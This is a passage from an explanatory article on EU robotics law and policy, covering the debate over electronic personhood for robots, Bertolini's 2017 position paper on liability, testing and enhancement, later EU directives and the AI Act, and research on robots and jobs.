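Delvaux's own committee had commissioned a study, *European civil law rules in robotics* (2016), in which the French law professor Nathalie Nevejans called legal personality for robots unhelpful and inappropriate. She argued that robots have no will of their own, whereas companies, to which they are usually compared, act through human beings.

Nevejans was also one of the main people behind an open letter to the Commission in April 2018, which more than 150 experts from 14 European countries initially signed. They rejected the premise that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot, and thought that science fiction and sensational news had led people to overestimate what robots could do. They also argued that no existing form of legal personality would fit, because a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire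 human rights, and one modelled on a company or a trust would still need people to run it.

The comparison with companies is less of a problem than the signatories thought, at least for the version Bertolini had outlined, in which people would supply the robot's capital and a court could treat it as a separate pot of money. A stronger, practical objection is that making the robot a person adds little if insurance or a fund pays the victim, and could help a manufacturer limit its losses to the capital it had put into the robot. However, the critics made the plan sound firmer than it was. Parliament had only asked the Commission to study it, as one option for the distant future.

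euRobotics was among the critics too. It formulated its concerns together with Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing and automation, and the topic group gave its own response in a position paper in 2017. It is therefore hard to regard the resolution as the industry's own text, even though the electronic person had appeared in a euRobotics document five years earlier.

### Liability law since 2017

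The Commission never proposed the robot directive that Parliament had requested. In 2019 its expert group on liability and new technologies saw no need to make autonomous systems legal persons. Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, when its resolution on AI liability rejected legal personality and called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. As of December 2026, no EU law recognises robots as legal persons.

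In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases in which the victim has to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The topic group, which helps engineers to understand the law, lists "the adoption of the new Directive on liability for AI systems" among the EU's recent measures on its web page, but the directive was never adopted. The same page calls the AI Act a proposal, although it became law in 2024.

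The EU did reform its law on defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still applies to older ones. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

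If the pharmacy's robot is new enough for these rules to apply, the passer-by has a much better chance against the manufacturer, because she may no longer have to find the exact fault in software she has never seen. These rules are almost the opposite of the exemptions Bertolini suggested in 2014, since producers remain liable and become easier to sue, but they fit his older view that robots are products. Her claim against the pharmacy still depends on national law, because the EU has introduced neither a general duty to insure robots nor a common rule for their keepers. Bertolini also wrote the 2025 study for the Legal Affairs Committee, which recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. That liability would fill part of this gap.

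## The 2017 position paper on ethics, law and jobs

In March 2017, five weeks after the European Parliament's vote, the topic group presented a position paper at the European Robotics Forum in Edinburgh. Vincent Müller, the chair, presented the part on ethics, Andrea Bertolini the part on law, and Emilie Rademakers, an economist at KU Leuven, the part on jobs.

The legal part was a direct response to Parliament. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's notice of 14 March 2017, *Dr. Bertolini presents a position paper*, describes it as a paper on Parliament's report, and Bertolini cites the resolution by paragraph number. But the group had probably started work before the vote. According to Robohub's *Considering robot care, ethics, future tech at ERW2016*, a speaker called Vincent, presumably Müller, said in November 2016 that "we are developing a position statement from this group". The paper came too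 late to influence the resolution, but the Commission still had to decide how to respond to Parliament.

### Three workshops in Edinburgh

The forum drew 840 people and had 60 workshops, according to euRobotics' *ERF 2017 (Edinburgh, Scotland, UK)*. The topic group held three of them, one on ethics and one on jobs on 22 March, and one on law the next morning. The programme, euRobotics' *Workshops ERF 2017* (2017), lists three officials from the Commission's digital department. Anne Bajart opened the ethics workshop and helped to introduce the legal one, where Juha Heikkilä, the head of the robotics and AI unit, and Björn Juretzki were on the panel. The programme also lists Victor Negrescu, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, and Mihalis Kritikos, an analyst in the Parliament's foresight unit, which had helped with the resolution's code of conduct. It lists nobody from either institution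 for the workshop on jobs.

Kritikos had 20 minutes to explain Parliament's work to the legal workshop, and Bertolini had ten to present and discuss the group's paper. The panellists had three minutes each before the discussion. The officials could hear the group's advice, but the session served at least as much to explain Parliament's work to roboticists. Heikkilä's view, as recorded that day in Robohub's *ERF2017 in tweets* (2017), was that legislation can enable innovation and that the legal framework had to be "fit for purpose".

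Later the same day, Karin Röhricht of Fraunhofer IPA led a separate session on Nathalie Nevejans's study for Parliament, which had rejected legal personality for robots. euRobotics' *Workshop Digest* (2017) lists it among the forum's sessions on ethical and legal issues. Röhricht (2017), in *Ethical, legal and socio-economic topics in Europe*, then reported that euRobotics and her institute had concerns about the resolution. Bertolini was much more positive in his paper. He thought the resolution dealt with the main issues consistently and was of the greatest political and strategic importance, so the topic group and its parent association reacted somewhat differently.

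### Honesty towards users

In *The laws of robotics and autonomous vehicles*, the Italian lawyer Gallus quotes the paper's starting point for robotics policy: "agents have to act ethically right and maximise good consequences". These two standards can conflict. Müller had explained in his slides for euRobotics' 2015 workshop in Vienna that we judge actions by their consequences and by values such as justice and honesty, and that moral dilemmas involve conflicts of values or consequences.

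A companion robot in a nursing home might act delighted to see a resident with dementia. This makes her happier but gives her a false belief about the robot. If only consequences matter, the pretence may well be right, but a rule against deception would forbid it. The paper describes honesty, and especially not deceiving "users and customers", as the main value at issue. This suggests an objection to the robot's behaviour, but it does not settle how much comfort would be enough to justify a given degree of pretence.

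According to the paper, humans are responsible for their actions while robots and other machines are not, so the duty to be honest falls on people. Honesty is an understandable priority for an industry that needs its customers' trust, but many people affected by a robot are neither users nor customers, such as a worker it replaces or a neighbour it films. The workshop's announcement was broader and also mentioned respect for privacy and the question of whether actions were good for the public in the long run.

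Müller thought that lists of principles should distinguish what the law already requires from further ethical obligations. He argued this about the robotics principles of EPSRC, a British research funder, in *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (Müller 2017), which appeared a month after the forum. The distinction is useful when considering honesty. Consumer law already prohibited companies from misleading buyers about what a robot could do, but EU law had no general rule that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. The AI Act has required this since August 2026, except where it is obvious. That rule would not help the resident, who may know that the robot is a machine and still believe that it is fond of her.

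### Bertolini's three questions

Bertolini wrote the legal part, which Robohub published in full as *The legal issues of robotics* (2017). He began by rejecting the claim that current law cannot handle robots. He called it a mistake to start with the question of what a robot is (the "ontological" approach). His "functional" approach is to ask which existing rules apply to robots, what incentives those rules create, and whether those incentives are desirable.

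The pharmacy's delivery robot broke a passer-by's wrist. Many people in her position would give up on proving a defect, so the manufacturer has less incentive to improve the software.

The method is sensible, but it requires evidence about how companies, insurers and victims respond to legal rules, and Bertolini's short paper has none. The third question also cannot be answered by looking at incentives alone. A rule that makes robots cheaper to insure may leave some victims with less money, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is desirable.

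**Definitions.** As in RoboLaw, Bertolini wanted separate rules for different kinds of robot. He proposed one very broad definition, including software without a body, and narrower definitions for classes of machine that the law could treat alike. With a narrow general definition, companies would argue about whether their products were robots. Parliament also wanted subcategories, but it described a smart robot as having at least a minor physical support and some autonomy. Bertolini used such features only to sort robots into classes. His solution would probably not end these arguments, since a company could instead dispute which class its product belonged to.

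**Liability.** Bertolini leaned towards risk management, one of the two approaches Parliament had left open. Under this approach, whoever can best reduce and insure a risk pays. He argued that because people and machines increasingly work together, product liability and ordinary negligence law both apply to the same accident. This overlap leads to uncertainty and lawsuits, and makes new products hard to insure.

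He also suggested a "one-stop-shop", in which the victim claims from one party without working out everyone's share of the blame. If the law named the pharmacy, the passer-by would claim from the pharmacy's insurer, which could then pursue the manufacturer if the software was at fault. Choosing whom to name is hard because the pharmacy can shut the gate, the manufacturer can improve the navigation, and both can buy insurance. Bertolini thought the choice depended on the kind of robot, its market and whether insurance was available, and he kept compensation funds and exemptions for users or manufacturers as alternatives.

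**Electronic personhood.** Bertolini still held that legal personality could only be a practical tool, as it is for companies. He now thought it might particularly suit software without a body, as a way to register, insure and manage it. He thought Parliament had meant only a practical tool of this kind. That is a generous reading, because Parliament had proposed the status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which makes it depend on the machine's abilities. Software without a body, Bertolini's best candidate, would also have fallen outside Parliament's description of a smart robot.

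Alan Winfield, who spoke at the ethics workshop, regretted that personhood had received so much attention. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), he wrote that much else in the proposals was good, especially the code of ethical conduct for roboticists.

### Testing, standards and a robotics agency

Insurers need to know how often a robot hurts people, and laboratory tests reveal little about the risk on a busy pavement. Bertolini therefore wanted uniform rules for testing robots outside laboratories, even among people, with clear standards for safety, insurance and how experiments are managed. Parliament had similarly asked for common criteria for member states to use in choosing where to allow experiments, but Bertolini placed more emphasis on limiting the discretion of local authorities. This would suit a company that wants to test the same delivery robot in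 several cities. But a city council answers to the people who share the pavement with the robot, and Bertolini did not explain who would represent them if councils had less say.

The AI Act now has EU-wide rules on testing in real-world conditions. As adopted in 2024, it lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, for up to six months, extendable once by the same period. They must submit a plan to a national authority and obtain participants' informed consent. This is some of what Bertolini wanted, but it does not entitle anyone to put a robot on a pavement, which national and local rules still govern. Consent is also difficult to obtain in a street, because testers cannot ask every passer-by.

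Bertolini considered technical standards the most effective way to make robots safe, because a manufacturer that follows them knows in advance what it has to do, but he complained that they take too long to write. He thought that a European robotics agency, which Parliament had also proposed, could set standards for use even outside Europe, and that other leading economies would otherwise set them first. This was a more ambitious role than Parliament had proposed, which was mainly to provide expertise to public authorities. An agency might not be faster, since much of the delay comes from getting companies and experts to agree.

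He was right about the delay. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management. The standards were not ready in time, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing a postponement. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws.

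The EU has no robotics agency as of December 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, national authorities check machinery, and the European standards bodies still write most of the technical standards.

The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies to the safety of robots as machines. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, the new Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027, and AI with a safety function in a collaborative robot, one that works next to people, may count as high-risk under the AI Act.

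The Machinery Regulation deals with several of the problems that worried the group. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024), an article in the *Oslo Law Review*, welcomes its coverage of autonomy, behaviour that changes through learning, and robots that leave the factory for everyday surroundings. Manufacturers will have to assess foreseeable dangers from changes in a machine's behaviour after sale. For example, the manufacturer of a delivery robot that can learn new routes should consider whether it could learn to leave the premises. An independent body will also have to check safety components that keep learning. The regulation covers machines in general and leaves much of the detail to separate standards, such as those for industrial robots and personal care robots. This is close to the arrangement Bertolini wanted, although such standards existed before his paper.

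### Enhancement and privacy

Bertolini expected human enhancement, the use of robotics to exceed ordinary human abilities, to become perhaps the most important bioethical issue of the near future. He thought general principles such as dignity, equality and self-determination were too vague to settle which changes to the body the law should allow. He proposed that dignity should be "objective and external", so that it could limit people's own choices, and that the law should consider whether a change is reversible.

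Suppose a warehouse worker wants to replace a healthy hand with a stronger artificial one. On Bertolini's view, the law could forbid the operation even though she consents, while allowing her to wear a removable powered glove. Courts have overridden consent on grounds of dignity before. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-throwing, although the man who was thrown wanted to keep his job. The case also shows why many people dislike the principle, which lets others decide what a person's dignity requires.

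Parliament had been more concerned with patients who depend on their devices. It wanted hospitals to have robot ethics committees, and it wanted independent trusted bodies to be able to maintain vital implants. Bertolini's limits on choice therefore went well beyond the resolution. He admitted that the EU had a weaker legal basis to act on this topic than on his others, and suggested relying on citizens' freedom to move between member states.

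On privacy, Bertolini argued that consent is rarely informed and often not much of a choice, because people who refuse to share their data cannot use the product. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, requires data protection "by design", but this duty did not yet apply. He wanted standards specifying what the duty meant for each class of robot. For a care robot, a standard might require the camera to switch off in the bathroom. He also wanted producers to compensate consumers for their data with services after the sale.

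The data protection regulation has applied since May 2018, but its duty of protection by design is still general and does not list measures for each kind of robot. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users obtain the data that their connected products generate. Manufacturers need a contract with the user before they can use the non-personal data, but they do not have to offer a service in return. Bertolini's compensation would go to the robot's owner, and not to a visitor or passer-by whom the robot films without consent.

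### Robots and jobs

Rademakers called her talk in Edinburgh "Why are there still so many jobs?", also the title of a 2015 article by the American economist David Autor, who argued that automation replaces people in some tasks but makes them more productive in others. After her, Leroux reviewed the research on technology and employment for RockEU, and Thilo Zimmermann of Fraunhofer IPA spoke about lifelong learning. Rademakers then presented the group's economic position. The best guide to the group's argument is these talks, together with earlier remarks by Maarten Goos, its contact for economics.

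Leroux's talk almost certainly drew on a report for RockEU on nearly the same theme by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *ELS issues in robotics and steps to consider them. Part 1*. They reviewed existing studies and concluded that past technology had mostly changed which jobs people did, and had little effect, or even a positive one, on the number of jobs. Computers had reduced the share of routine, mid-skilled jobs but had increased the overall demand for labour. They expected this to continue, and saw rising inequality as the main problem. They advised helping workers acquire the skills that employers would need, but admitted that nobody yet knew exactly which skills those were.

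Goos had been more optimistic on a panel at the 2015 forum in Vienna. According to Robohub's *‘Robots or jobs’ is key focus of #ERF2015* (2015), he said that robots generally increase employment because they raise productivity and so generate income. He dismissed forecasts that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs as "a set of subjective guesses". This describes the best-known forecast, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford in 2013, fairly well. Experts judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and a statistical model extended their judgements to about 700. The reliance on these judgements is a good reason to distrust the forecast, but it isn't evidence that robots create jobs.

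Mady Delvaux, who later drafted Parliament's report, was on the same panel and remained more worried than Goos. Her draft report raised the possibility of a general basic income, but the full Parliament left this out and asked the Commission to monitor job trends. Many members opposed such measures for their own reasons, so it is hard to tell from the vote whether the economists at euRobotics had persuaded anyone.

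SPARC, the robotics partnership, took a similar position to the group's in a briefing for the public, Robohub's *Robots and jobs* (2018). It argued that robots perform tasks, not whole jobs, and contrasted two American findings. One study found that each robot introduced between 1990 and 2007 coincided with the loss of 6.2 jobs in the surrounding area. The robot industry's own federation countered that American industry installed about 135,000 robots between 2010 and 2015, mainly in car making, while carmakers added 230,000 jobs. The second finding is much weaker because the car industry was recovering from the financial crisis and would have hired people anyway.

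European studies have given the group's view more support. *The impact of industrial robots on the EU economy*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, linked robots to a small increase in employment between 1995 and 2015. The effect was slightly negative in the first decade and slightly positive in the second, and robots did not seem to reduce the share of low-skilled workers. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) followed workers in 16 countries between 1998 and 2017 and found that slightly fewer people lost their jobs in industries that used more robots. The effects were larger in countries with low or average labour costs. They were also larger for workers in routine occupations, which would be unexpected if robots were mainly replacing those workers.

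These results cover industrial robots, which are concentrated in a few places. Three researchers, two of them from the Commission, pointed out in Social Europe's *Robots, jobs and the future of work* (2021) that the German car industry had 27 percent of Europe's robots in 2017 but less than 1 percent of its jobs. In a survey the same year, 72 percent of Europeans said that robots and AI steal people's jobs. The researchers thought this fear was exaggerated, and they were probably right about the robots of that time. But the effects of machines that repeat one movement in a car factory are poor evidence of how robots that can learn to clean hotel rooms or stock shelves will affect jobs.

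More recent work suggests that training may not be the only remedy. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change in Western Europe*, found that recessions affect the replacement of routine work by computers and automation more sharply in countries with looser labour rules. This is probably because hiring and firing costs fall further there during a recession. Their study is not about robots in particular, but it implies that dismissal rules, as well as workers' skills, influence how quickly routine jobs disappear.
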